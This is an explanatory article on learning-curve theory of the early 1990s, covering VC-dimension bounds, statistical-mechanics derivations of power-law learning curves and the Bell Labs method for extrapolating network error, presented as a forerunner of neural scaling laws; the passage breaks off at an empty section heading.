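# Learning-curve theory of the early 1990s as a forerunner of neural scaling laws

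## What is a learning curve, and what did worst-case theory say about its shape?

A learning curve plots how often a trained system errs on new cases against the number of examples used to train it. In the early 1990s physicists and computer scientists worked out what shape these curves should have for neural networks, and often found a power law, in which the error falls as a fixed power of the number of examples. In the first of two central papers, *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992), Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby derived learning curves with the methods physicists use for disordered materials. In the second, a year later, Cortes, Jackel, Solla, Vapnik and Denker at AT&T Bell Laboratories fitted power laws to small training runs to predict the error of large ones. Since 2017 researchers have fitted similar formulas, now called neural scaling laws, to far larger networks.

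There was a theory of learning curves before physicists began studying them. It also had power laws with fixed exponents, but these were limits on the error in the worst case.

### Training error, generalization error and the learning curve

A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights so that the outputs match the labels in a list of examples. The training error is the network's average error on those examples. The generalization error, or test error, is its average error on new examples drawn from the same source. The source matters because what is learned from one may not apply to another. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the example of an animal that has learned in the savannah which plants are good to eat and may find the lesson useless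 in a rain forest.

The two errors can differ greatly. A network with enough weights can fit every training example and still do badly on new ones.

A learning curve is the generalization error as a function of m, the number of training examples. The error varies between training sets of the same size, so *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines the curve as an average over all random training sets of each size. To estimate it, an experimenter picks several values of m, trains a new network on each of several random training sets of each size, tests the networks on held-out examples, and averages their errors for each m.

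Neural-network researchers often also use "learning curve" for a plot of error against the number of training steps on a fixed set of data. Viering and Loog call this plot a training curve, and they note that Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 paper on the perceptron, an early neural network, already used "learning curve" this way. A training curve shows whether more computation on the same examples still helps, while a learning curve in the original sense shows whether more examples would help.

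### A power law with a floor

The formula at issue is

error = a + b/m^c.

Here a is the floor, the error that remains however many examples the network gets; b sets the scale; and c, the exponent, determines how fast the error above the floor shrinks. For example, two networks with a floor of 2% can both err 12% of the time after 100 examples, one with c = 1 (and b = 10) and the other with c = 1/2 (and b = 1).

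| m | error, c = 1 | excess over floor | error, c = 1/2 | excess over floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| 200 | 7% | 5% | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| 400 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7% | 5% |
| 1,600 | 2.6% | 0.6% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| 6,400 | 2.2% | 0.2% | 3.25% | 1.25% |

Halving the excess takes 2^(1/c) times as many examples. That is twice as many when c = 1, four times as many when c = 1/2, and 1,024 times as many when c = 0.1.

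Taking logarithms of the excess gives log(error − a) = log b − c log m, which is a straight line with slope −c on a log-log plot. In the c = 1/2 column, each fourfold increase in m moves the point 0.602 to the right and 0.301 down, in base-10 logarithms. The logarithm of the raw error falls by 0.234 between 100 and 400 examples, then by 0.192 and 0.141 over the next two fourfold increases, so its plot flattens as the error approaches its floor, a. Estimating c from a log-log plot therefore requires a good value for a.

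Viering and Loog reviewed decades of curve fitting and report that this form often fits well and that the floor seems necessary for real tasks. They also describe studies in which an exponential fitted better, and conclude that no single formula fits all learning curves.

### Realizable and unrealizable rules

Whether the floor is zero depends first on whether the network can represent the rule behind the examples. A rule is realizable if some setting of the weights reproduces it exactly. For example, the majority rule on 50 inputs, each 0 or 1, outputs 1 when more than half the inputs are 1. A single unit that adds its inputs with equal weights and outputs 1 when the sum exceeds 25 computes this rule exactly, so the floor can be zero.

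The exclusive-or (XOR) rule outputs 1 when its two binary inputs differ and 0 when they match. The four possible input pairs form the corners of a square, with opposite corners sharing a label. A single unit can only divide the square with a straight line, and no line gets more than three corners right. If the four pairs are equally common, the unit will err at least 25% of the time after any amount of training, so the rule is unrealizable for this unit, with a = 0.25. Adding a layer of hidden units between input and output makes the rule realizable.

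### The VC dimension and its bounds

The older theory began with the question of how many examples are enough to guarantee a low error for any rule and any source of inputs. The argument is short for a network that can compute only a finite number K of rules, one of them the target. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues present it in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* as the standard result they meant to improve on.

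A rule whose generalization error is greater than ε has a chance of less than (1 − ε)^m of labeling m random examples all correctly, and this is less than e^(−εm). At most K rules are this bad, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is less than K e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to a small number δ gives ε = ln(K/δ)/m. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all the examples has a generalization error no greater than this ε. For a unit with 50 weights, each either +1 or −1, K is 2^50. With δ = 0.01, the limit on the error is 3.9% at 1,000 examples and 2.0% at 2,000. The limit follows a power law with c = 1 and no floor, and the number of weights affects b.

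If the weights vary continuously, K is infinite and the argument fails. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting the ways a network can label a given set of points. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, is the largest number of points for which the network, by changing its weights, can produce every possible assignment of 0s and 1s. For example, rules on a line that answer 1 to the right of some threshold and 0 to the left can label one point either way. With two points, they can never give 1 to the left one and 0 to the right one, so d = 1. Straight lines in the plane have d = 3, and they cannot produce the XOR labelling of the four corners of a square. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* gives d = n + 1 for linear rules with n inputs. For networks with several layers, researchers at the time commonly used the number of weights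 as a rough estimate of d.

Up to logarithmic factors, the VC bounds limit the generalization error to about d/m when the rule is realizable, and to the lowest error the network could reach plus about √(d/m) when it is not. The exponents are 1 and 1/2. They differ because error rates measured on a sample are noisy. A rule with true error p has an error rate on m examples that differs from p by roughly √(p(1 − p)/m). If even the best available rule errs fairly often, the learner has to compare rules using error rates with noise of order 1/√m. If a perfect rule exists, a single mistake is enough to reject a candidate, and an argument similar to the finite-K one applies.

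In the general case, Vapnik's explicit formula bounds the gap between training and generalization error by √((d(ln(2m/d) + 1) − ln η)/m), with probability 1 − η. For a single unit with 50 inputs, d = 51. With η = 0.05, the bound is 25 percentage points at 5,100 examples and 64 at 500. The latter is too loose to be useful, since tossing a coin gives an error of 50%.

Computer scientists reached the same kind of guarantee from a different starting point. Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning requires a learner to reach an error below ε with probability 1 − δ, in reasonable computing time, for every distribution of inputs. Servedio defends the last requirement by arguing that a learner may know little about the setting it must work in.

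### Why a worst-case limit is not a forecast

Practitioners complained that the bounds were far too pessimistic. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, traced this pessimism to three assumptions: that the target is the hardest one the network could face, that the inputs come from the worst possible distribution, and that the learner picks the rule with the largest generalization error among all those that fit the examples. A given network trained on given data would meet any of these conditions only by bad luck.

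Worst-case error can fall as a power law even when every actual learning curve falls exponentially, because the worst distribution may be different for each number of examples m. Suppose that inputs come in two kinds, and that the learner already has the label of the common kind but mislabels the rare kind until it has seen one. If the rare kind appears with probability ε, the expected error after m examples is ε(1 − ε)^m. For any fixed ε, this falls exponentially. With ε = 0.01, it is 0.37% at 100 examples and about 0.00004% at 1,000. But the worst ε for each m is close to 1/m, which gives an error of about 0.37/m, a power law with exponent c = 1. At 1,000 examples, this worst-case error is some 850 times higher than the error with ε = 0.01.

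*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that PAC bounds describe only the upper envelope of the learning curves, whereas anyone who measures a curve keeps the data source fixed. It proves that for realizable rules and the best possible learner, the guaranteed rate for a fixed source can only be exponential, 1/m, or arbitrarily slow. Threshold rules on a line have the 1/m rate, so the worst-case exponent is sometimes also the exponent for a fixed source.

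Martin and Mahoney (2017) note in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* that a learning curve need not be smooth just because its upper bound is. The curve can drop suddenly and still stay below the bound.

By 1990, experiments had shown that the VC dimension d does not by itself determine the shape of the learning curve. In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro trained single units with 50 inputs on between 40 and 500 examples, using twenty networks at each training-set size. One task was the majority rule on binary inputs. The other was a continuous version, in which the inputs are real numbers between 0 and 1 and the answer is 1 when their sum exceeds 25. Both tasks have the same VC dimension, but the error fell exponentially with the number of examples m on the binary task, while on the continuous task it followed 1/m,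 within a constant factor of a theoretical limit. All the measured curves lay below the worst-case bounds. Cohn and Tesauro compared only these two formulas, over little more than a tenfold range of m, so their data could not have revealed a power law with an exponent such as 0.7.

Even when the general bound has the right exponent, its constant can be too large. *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, analyzes linear rules with inputs and targets spread evenly over all directions. When m is much larger than d, a randomly chosen rule that fits the examples has an error of about 0.62d/m, while the general bound is 2d/m. With d = 50 and 1,000 examples, the error is about 3.1% and the bound is 10%.

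Networks trained on handwritten digits posed a harder puzzle, because they sometimes did well with fewer examples than weights, where the VC bounds guarantee nothing useful. Vapnik conjectured that backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the training error, reaches only a small part of what the network could compute, so its effective dimension is well below d. If he was right, the theory needed a smaller value of d. The physicists' results were harder to reconcile with the theory, because some of their curves had exponents other than 1 or 1/2, and changing d does not change the exponent.

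### The typical case

The alternative to worst-case analysis was to fix a distribution of inputs and a target, draw the training set at random, and calculate the average error. For all but the smallest networks, this requires a sum over all training sets and all settings of the weights that is hard to calculate, but physicists had encountered similar sums before.

Their model was the spin glass, an alloy in which magnetic atoms sit at random, frozen positions and pull on one another in conflicting ways. No two samples are alike, yet the energy per atom is almost the same in every large sample, and theorists had developed ways of averaging over the frozen randomness, which they call quenched disorder. Sompolinsky had worked on spin glasses and phase transitions, according to the Simons Foundation's *Haim Sompolinsky*. *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (Abbara, Aubin and colleagues,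 2019) gives the direct translation to learning. The weights correspond to the atoms' magnetic directions, the number of training mistakes to the energy, and the random examples to the frozen disorder. The theorist then lets both m and the number of weights, N, grow without limit while holding the ratio r = m/N, the examples per weight, fixed. In that limit the average describes nearly every training set, and in this sense it is the typical case.

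The simplest network shows how far the typical case can differ from the worst case. A single unit with N weights has a VC dimension of N, so any set of more than N points has some labelling that the unit cannot fit. But if the points are random and a coin toss decides each label, a large unit can almost always fit up to 2N of them. Physicists call 2N the unit's Gardner capacity. Between N and 2N points, there are labellings the unit cannot fit, but random labels hardly ever produce one.

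The typical-case approach had two weaknesses. It requires knowing the distribution of the inputs, which nobody knows for photographs or speech. And the replica method, the physicists' main tool for the averaging, relies on an exchange of limits that had no rigorous justification.

Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), in *Exhaustive Learning*, showed that a learning curve depends only on how generalization ability is distributed over the possible networks before training. Tishby, Levin and Solla had proposed a related statistical theory in 1989, in *Consistent Inference of Probabilities in Layered Networks*. Cohn and Tesauro took from both papers a test for the curve's shape: the error can fall exponentially if there is a gap near perfect generalization, meaning that no network is almost but not quite right. In their own preliminary study of the majority rule, they found an exponential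 curve but no gap, which they could not explain.

The people involved were a small group centered on AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Tishby took his doctorate in Jerusalem in 1985 and was on the research staff of MIT and Bell Labs until 1991, according to the Hebrew University's *Prof. Naftali Tishby*. Sompolinsky was a professor in Jerusalem from 1986 and also held a post at Bell Labs until 2000, according to the Kempner Institute's *Haim Sompolinsky*. Seung went from a postdoctoral position in Jerusalem to the theoretical physics department at Bell Labs, as the Brain Preservation Foundation records. Solla and Denker wrote *Exhaustive Learning* with Schwartz and Samalam and later co-wrote the Bell Labs prediction paper. Vapnik, who had by then joined the company's laboratory at Holmdel, was also a co-author of the prediction paper. In his 1991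 paper on risk minimization, he thanked Solla and Jackel for helping him make the worst-case theory clear to neural-network researchers.

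## How did Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby derive a power law?

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby calculated the typical learning curve of a network whose training includes random noise. They found that the error of a smooth network, one with continuously varying weights and smooth response functions, approaches its floor as an inverse power of the number of examples, m. Their earlier letter, *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, 1990), had already given the exponent as c = 1. Both papers also describe other networks whose error stays high and then drops to zero at a particular number of examples.

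### Training as a random process

The calculation uses two networks, which physicists call the teacher and the student. The teacher has fixed weights and labels the examples, and the student adjusts its own weights using only those labelled examples. Because the theorist knows the teacher's weights, they can calculate the student's generalization error from the student's weights.

The inputs are independent random numbers, spread equally in every direction. Biehl (2021) goes through two of the 1992 calculations in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited* and points out that real inputs usually form clusters that carry information about the classes. The random inputs have no such clusters, so the student learns about the rule only from the labels.

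Seung and colleagues assumed that training is noisy and runs long enough that the starting weights no longer matter, rather than modeling a particular training algorithm. They also assumed that the probability of ending at any given setting of the weights is proportional to e^(−E/T), where E is the training error summed over all m examples and T, the temperature, measures the noise. Physicists call this the Gibbs distribution and use it to describe the atoms of a warm material. Choosing a network from it is called Gibbs learning.

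Suppose one setting makes 10 mistakes on the training set and another makes 15. The first is e (about 2.7) times as likely as the second at T = 5, and about 22,000 times as likely at T = 0.5. At T = 0, only the settings with the fewest mistakes remain, all equally likely.

### Low error against many settings

Weight settings with low error are extremely rare. For a perceptron, a single unit that outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign of its weighted input, the generalization error is the angle between the student's and the teacher's weight vectors, divided by 180°. Two random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so an untrained student is wrong about half the time. With N = 1,000 weights, only about 1 setting in 2^505 has an error below 25%.

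Training must overcome these numbers. Write e^(N s(ε)) for the number of settings with generalization error ε, or their volume if the weights are continuous. The quantity s is the entropy per weight. If the training error of a setting is close to its generalization error, the Gibbs distribution multiplies its probability by e^(−mε/T). The total probability of ending with error ε is then proportional to

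e^(N [s(ε) − (r/T) ε]),

where r = m/N, as before. The first term in the brackets favors errors that many settings share, and the second favors low errors. When N is large, the error with the highest value in the brackets takes nearly all the probability. With 1,000 weights, an advantage of just 0.01 makes one error e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as another, and with 10,000 weights the factor is e^100.

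This is why the theory holds r fixed while N grows. If m grew more slowly than N, the entropy would always dominate and the student would learn nothing.

### The smooth network at high temperature

The formula above treats the training error as if it were the generalization error. This approximation becomes exact in the high-temperature limit, in which T and r both grow while r/T stays fixed. Biehl describes this limit as one where "almost nothing is learned from infinitely many examples". Each example has very little influence, and the student needs so many that its average error on them precisely measures the generalization error.

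The power law for smooth networks takes only a few lines to derive in this limit. Let a be the lowest generalization error the network can reach. Close to the best setting, a smooth error surface is approximately a quadratic bowl, so with suitable axes

error = a + ½(k₁u₁² + k₂u₂² + … + k_N u_N²),

where u₁ is the distance from the best setting along the first direction, k₁ is the curvature in that direction, and so on. Putting this into e^(−m × error/T) gives each u a bell-shaped distribution with mean zero and variance T/(mk). The average of ½ku² is therefore T/(2m) in every direction. The curvature cancels, because the weights stray further along a shallow direction but each step there costs less. Adding up the N directions gives

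error = a + NT/(2m) = a + T/(2r).

This is a power law with a floor, where c = 1 and b = NT/2. For N = 1,000 and T = 5, b is 2,500, so the excess error is 0.05 after 50,000 examples and 0.025 after 100,000.

The details of the task affect only a. The exponent comes from the finite number of weights and an error surface that curves in every direction around its minimum. A direction in which the error does not change adds nothing to the excess, and if N were infinite the sum would diverge.

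At lower temperatures, a second source of error is that a finite training set shifts the minimum of the training error a distance of order 1/√m from the true minimum. The excess error depends on the square of this distance, so it is again of order 1/m. The exponent is therefore 1 even without noise in the training, and even when the rule is unrealizable, where the worst-case VC bound has an exponent of 1/2. The VC bound must allow for rules that differ greatly from the best one but are almost as good. With a single smooth minimum, the rules that are almost as good lie close to the best one and make nearly the same errors.

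A perceptron with continuous weights is not smooth in this sense, because its output jumps from −1 to +1. But the same balance of error and entropy gives its learning curve, and Biehl's solution is equivalent to

error = (1/π) arctan(πT/r).

| r/T | error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 40.2% |
| 5 | 17.9% |
| 10 | 9.7% |
| 20 | 5.0% |

For large r/T this is close to T/r, so the exponent is again 1. It is twice the excess of the smooth network because the perceptron's error rises in proportion to the distance from the best setting, rather than to its square. Biehl reports that more exact methods confirm the exponent but change the constant b. At T = 0, for example, the high-temperature formula gives zero error instead of the 0.62/r mentioned earlier. The exponent doesn't depend on Gibbs learning either, since *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013)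 reports a 1/r decay for many different ways of training a perceptron.

### The annealed approximation and replicas

At ordinary temperatures, the calculation has to account for differences between training sets. The typical learning curve follows from the average of log Z over training sets, where Z is the sum of e^(−E/T) over all settings of the weights. This average is hard to calculate, so the annealed approximation replaces it with the logarithm of the average of Z, which is much easier.

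The average of log Z can be far from the logarithm of the average of Z. If Z is 1 for half the training sets and e^100 for the other half, the first is 50 and the second is 99.3. A few unusual training sets can dominate the average of Z. In effect, the approximation lets the examples adjust along with the weights to reach a low error.

The annealed average causes little error for a realizable rule, because the target weights fit every possible example. Seung and colleagues compared the annealed and high-temperature theories with the exact theory of the perceptron and found both very accurate for realizable rules. For unrealizable rules, both theories generally gave the learning curve the wrong shape. Some examples of an unrealizable rule conflict with any good setting of the weights, and the annealed average gives too much weight to training sets that happen to contain few such examples.

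The replica method calculates the average of log Z itself. It uses the identity that log Z is the limit of (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n goes to zero. For a whole number n, Zⁿ describes n copies, or replicas, of the network trained on the same examples, and its average is manageable. The theorist finds a formula for this average at whole numbers and then extends it to n = 0. The method is still the more accurate but more laborious choice, and *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) describes the same trade-off for networks with a hidden layer.

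For unrealizable rules, replica calculations showed effects that the simpler theories miss. A higher temperature can lower the generalization error, so some noise in training may help. The training error can also have many almost equally good minima separated by high barriers, as in a spin glass, and a real training run could get stuck in any of them.

### Networks that jump

The power law depends on weights that can approach the target gradually. A perceptron whose weights can only be +1 or −1 has no settings arbitrarily close to the target. With 1,000 weights, changing just one produces an error of 2%, and only 1,000 settings are this close. There are too few settings near the target for entropy to outweigh their errors, so the learning curve has no gradual final stage.

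In the high-temperature limit, Biehl gives the critical point as r/T = 1.69. Solving the equations at that point shows that the error drops straight from about 30% to zero. The poor state persists as a local optimum until r/T = 2.08, and a student stuck in it would still err about 19% of the time just before it disappears. Biehl warns that such states can greatly delay training.

Without training noise, the replica method puts the jump at r = 1.245, or 1,245 examples for 1,000 weights. Haussler and colleagues, including Seung and Tishby, note in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* that this value agrees with computer enumeration of every weight setting in networks of up to 32 weights. They also prove, without replicas, that any student that fits all its examples has reached zero error by r = 1.448, a value Gardner and Derrida had found earlier. Baum and Lyuu had already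 proved the jump for inputs of +1 and −1 in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (1991), with a looser limit of r = 2.0821. The cruder bounds that depend only on the number of rules or the VC dimension require on the order of N^(3/2) examples.

Finding the target is a separate problem. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists four algorithms that can solve the task, at least outside a window from about r = 1 to r = 1.5, which contains the jump.

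In their 1991 conference paper, *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby also studied a perceptron with discrete weights and a linear output. At low temperatures, its performance jumps from poor to good rather than to perfect, and its error then decays exponentially to zero. Simulations agreed closely with the approximate theory at high temperatures and with its general form at low ones.

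The jump is also easy to remove. *Unrealizable Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks* (1995) found that in the high-temperature limit it disappears once the noise exceeds a certain level. In Haussler and colleagues' bound on the learning curve, it vanished at an error floor of about 2% when they added noise to the inputs, and at 1.2% when they removed the settings closest to the target. A jump may therefore be rare in practice, where few rules are exactly realizable.

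### Exponents other than 1

Haussler and colleagues wanted to know how much of this physics they could prove. They grouped the possible rules by generalization error and multiplied the number of rules in each group by the chance that a rule with that error fits all m examples. Their bound on the learning curve is the largest error at which the entropy, the logarithm of the number of rules, is at least the negative logarithm of that chance. If the entropy curve has several humps, the learning curve can have several sudden drops.

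They then proved that such shapes are possible. For nearly any entropy curve, they constructed a set of rules, a target and a source of inputs for which the worst rule that fits the examples does about as badly as the bound allows. For example, if the entropy rises as √ε near zero error, this worst-case error falls with exponent c = 2. The constructed rules are artificial, but the proof shows that neither 1 nor 1/2 is a universal exponent.

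In one of their more natural examples, the shape of the learning curve depends on the target. The rules are conjunctions, which output 1 when every input in some chosen subset of N binary inputs is 1. If the target always outputs 1, each random example rules out every conjunction containing an input that was 0, which eliminates about half the remaining inputs. After roughly log₂ N examples, or 10 for N = 1,024, no wrong rule is left and the error drops suddenly to zero. If the target always outputs 0 instead, with the same network and inputs, the bound falls slowly as a power law with c = 1, apart from a logarithmic factor. The relevant number of examples, m, also grows with log N here, rather than in proportion to N as it usually does.

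Unrealizable rules can have unusual exponents too. For a ±1 perceptron with noisy inputs, Haussler and colleagues derived four upper bounds on the same learning curve. Ignoring logarithms, the bounds on excess error fall with exponents of 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 2, from loosest to tightest. An exponent taken from a bound may therefore reflect how much the theorist knew about the problem.

Their theorems cover only finite sets of rules, which excludes networks with continuous weights. They added that they knew of no natural example of an infinite set whose learning curve was not a power law.

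In *Four Types of Learning Curves* (1992), Shun-ichi Amari, Naotake Fujita and Shigeru Shinomoto had proposed a classification that includes continuous weights. They used the annealed approximation and assumed that the student is chosen at random from the weight settings that remain plausible after m examples. With noiseless labels, the exponent c is 1 if a single setting is correct and 2 if the correct settings fill a region of weight space. With noisy labels, c is 1/2 for a network that gives definite answers, while for a network that outputs probabilities, c is 1 and the error has a floor.

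The student's chance of erring on the next example is the fraction of surviving settings that the example eliminates. If a region of correct settings always survives and the volume of wrong ones shrinks as 1/m, the next example eliminates a volume of order 1/m², which gives the exponent of 2. The exponent of 1/2 is less certain because it applies the annealed approximation to noisy labels, and Seung and colleagues had found that the approximation generally fails when no setting fits the data.

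Müller, Finke and colleagues, including Amari, tested the last of the four types on networks with a hidden layer in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves* (1995). For a network that outputs probabilities and is fitted by maximum likelihood, the theory predicts an excess error of N/(2m), where error is the average negative log probability of the correct label. The group trained networks with up to 256 weights on up to 32,768 examples from a random teacher network of the same design, and repeated each measurement with 128 to 512 training sets.

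For a network with 108 weights, theory puts b at 54. The learning curve had three parts:

- Below about 400 examples, the excess fell as 1/m but with b = 24, as if less than half the weights were in use. The student's hidden units had not yet specialized to match particular hidden units of the teacher.
- From about 500 to 3,000 examples, it fell faster than 1/m, and an added term in 1/m² fitted the data.
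- Above 3,000 examples, or about 28 per weight, it followed 1/m, with a fitted b of 57.

A network about twice as large reached the final stage only after 5,000 examples, and the largest had not reached it after 32,768. Müller and colleagues concluded that almost all practical work would happen before the final stage, in the range where the measured exponent is greater than 1.

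## How did the Bell Labs group use a power law to predict a network's error?

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby calculated learning curves for targets they had chosen, but the engineers at Bell Labs had a large database of handwritten digits and no formula for the target. They also had more candidate networks than they could feasibly train. In *Learning Curves*, a paper for the 1993 NIPS conference on neural networks, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues described how they trained a candidate on a few smaller samples, fitted a power law with a floor to its errors, and used the fit to predict the error it would have if trained on the full database.

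### Learning curves that cross

Training just a few candidate classifiers on the full database could use up all the available computer time. Training every candidate on 10,000 examples and keeping the best one is faster, but the ranking can change as the training set grows because learning curves can cross. Cortes and colleagues sketched a case in which the best of three classifiers at 10,000 examples is the wrong choice for any database of more than 15,000.

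In a made-up example, one network's error after training on m examples is 0.05 + 2/√m, and a larger network's is 0.03 + 4/√m. At 2,500 examples, the smaller network has the lower error, 9% against 11%. Both have an error of 7% at 10,000 examples, and at 40,000 the larger network has the lower error, 5% against 6%.

Later studies found many such crossings. In one comparison that Viering and Loog describe, the curves for decision trees and logistic regression, a simpler linear method, crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. Logistic regression was better on small samples and decision trees on large ones. Some of the other 21 pairs may also cross with more data than was available.

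### The sum and the difference

Fitting a + b/m^c to test errors alone is difficult because the estimate of c depends on the value chosen for a. Cortes and colleagues got around this by also using the training error, which costs almost nothing extra to measure. A network can adapt to the accidents of a small training set, so its training error starts low and rises as the set grows. They assumed that it rises toward the same floor as the test error, and at the same rate:

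test error = a + b/m^c

training error = a − b/m^c.

The training and test errors add up to 2a at every training-set size. Their difference is 2b/m^c, because the floor a cancels. On a log-log plot, the sum is a horizontal line and the difference is a straight line with slope −c. The experimenter measures both errors at several moderate sizes, draws the two lines, reads off a, b and c, and extrapolates to larger training sets.

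The following example is invented:

| m | training error | test error | sum | difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 4,000 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 64,000 (predicted) | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The sum is 0.10 at both measured sizes, so a = 0.05. The difference halves when m quadruples, so c = 1/2. Going from 4,000 to 64,000 examples multiplies m by 16 and so divides the difference by 4. The predicted test error is then 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.055.

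The two test errors alone would allow very different predictions. A power law that passes through 0.09 and 0.07 and has no floor falls to 0.042 at 64,000 examples, while one with a floor just below 0.07 stays close to 0.07.

For smooth networks, the assumed symmetry has a simple explanation. Along one direction near the best setting, the true error is a + ½ku², where u is the distance from that setting and k is the curvature. A finite training set adds a random slope to this curve, so the training error is a + ½ku² − gu, with g of order 1/√m. It also shifts the whole curve up or down, but this averages out. Training finds the minimum at u = g/k, where the training error is a − g²/(2k) and the true error is a + g²/(2k), so the two errors are equally far below and above a. Since g² is of order 1/m, both gaps shrink with exponent c = 1.

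Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari had already analyzed the relation between the two curves in *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks*. Related results by Amari and Murata, which Viering and Loog summarize, show that the symmetry depends on how the network learns. For a network that outputs probabilities, maximum-likelihood training puts the test error N/(2m) above the floor, a, and the training error the same distance below it. Under Gibbs learning, the noisy training that Seung and colleagues assumed, the test error is a + N/m and the training error is a. Half the sum of the two errors would then overestimate the floor by N/(2m).

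Cortes and colleagues had a remedy for such cases. If the training error is a − b′/m^c, with b′ different from b, the difference between the test and training errors still gives a straight line, from which the experimenter can read c and the sum b + b′. The experimenter then finds the values of b and b′ with that sum that keep b′ × test error + b × training error constant across training-set sizes. This method adds a fourth parameter and still requires both errors to have the same exponent.

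### From single units to LeNet

The first experiments used single units that draw a linear boundary. In one, a unit with 256 inputs was trained to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, a rule it could not reproduce exactly. Cortes and colleagues drew ten training sets of each size and averaged the errors. They fitted the two lines to results from training sets of up to 2,560 examples, about ten per weight, and extrapolated the curves to about 15,000 examples. They called the prediction excellent, but added that linear boundaries are inadequate for many real tasks.

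They next trained a fully connected network with 100 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs (about 1,100 weights) on another unrealizable digit task, this time with 20 training sets of each size. The sum and difference again followed straight lines from intermediate sizes onward. The experiment supported the assumed form of the curves for a network with a hidden layer, but they did not report an extrapolation from it.

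The group tested its method in practice on LeNet, a digit-recognition network developed at Bell Labs, and a new version with more feature maps. A feature map is a grid of hidden units that all respond to the same small pattern, each at a different place in the image. The full database had 60,000 digits from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and training the new version on all of them would take three weeks. Training on 12,000 digits had already made it obvious that the new network would beat the old one on the full database, but the group wanted to know by how much.

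The Bell Labs group fitted the power laws to three points from the new network. The predicted test error at 60,000 digits was less than half the old network's, so they went ahead with the full training. The measured errors agreed well with the predictions.

The group already knew which network would perform best, so the LeNet experiment did not test whether the method works when learning curves cross. None of the paper's experiments shows the method identifying a network that performs worse on small samples but best on large ones.

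The three points gave six measurements for fitting three parameters, because each point includes both a training and a test error. A stronger objection than the small number of points is that a correct forecast at one large size may be weak evidence for the exponent. In the invented example above, changing c from 1/2 to 1 lowers the prediction at 64,000 examples only from 5.5% to about 5.1%, because nearly all the remaining error is the floor.

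Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, complain that Cortes and colleagues' paper does not say clearly which training-set sizes were used in the fit. They add that its plots show how much the errors vary between training sets, but the fitted model ignores this variation. The forecasts therefore have no error bars. Mohr and van Rijn know of no earlier paper that fitted a learning-curve model to data, and of no other paper that fitted training and test errors together. Cohn and Tesauro had, however, compared two formulas with measured curves in 1990. The survey also mistakenly classifies the curves in Cortes and colleagues' paper as plots of error against training iterations. The paper defines them as average errors at each training-set size.

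### What the 1992 theory supplied

Cortes and colleagues called their method "principled because of its theoretical foundation", and the only theoretical work they cited was the 1992 paper by Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby. They credited the statistical-mechanics calculations with showing that training and test error approach a common floor symmetrically, with an exponent between 1/2 and 1. The main result of Cortes's doctoral thesis at the University of Rochester, *Prediction of generalization ability in learning machines* (1993), is a method for predicting the generalization error. The thesis also contains new calculations of the gap between training and generalization error for simple learning machines.

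The theory gave the digit experiments only limited support. It covered simple classifiers with very many weights. Seung and colleagues had also found that their two easier approximations generally give the wrong curve for unrealizable rules, the kind Bell Labs faced. Even the replica method had not settled the exponent, c, so an engineer had to measure it. *Statistical Mechanics of Soft Margin Classifiers* cites two values for a perceptron that learns a realizable rule from noisy examples, 1/2 from the simplest version of the replica calculation and 2/3 from a more elaborate one.

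The Bell Labs group found that the exponent, c, was smaller for harder tasks, which no theory had predicted. The error on a harder task therefore approaches its floor, a, more slowly, and the floor is also higher. The group plotted c against a for three tasks, using classifiers with 256 inputs, and the plot covers exponents from 0.6 to 0.9 and floors up to 20%. The group could also make a task harder by strengthening the weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits what the classifier can represent.

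Based on results for classifiers with fewer and more inputs, the group suspected that the pattern arose because the number of inputs was finite, while the theory assumes that it grows without limit.

Another possible explanation is that the measured exponents mix the two power laws of the VC bounds, 1/m for realizable rules and 1/√m for unrealizable ones. A task with a low floor might behave like a realizable one until the training set is large enough for the noise in the error rates to matter. Suppose the excess error is √(a/r) + 1/r, where a is the floor and r is the number of examples per weight. Between r = 10 and r = 100, the average slope on a log-log plot gives an exponent of 1 for a floor of zero, 0.78 for a floor of 2% and 0.64 for a floor of 20%. If so, the exponents on unrealizable tasks would drift toward 1/2 as m grows, and extrapolations would underestimate the excess error.

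Viering and Loog list two other studies with evidence that the exponent and the floor are related. They describe most results on what determines the fitted parameters as quite preliminary.

### When the two lines disappear

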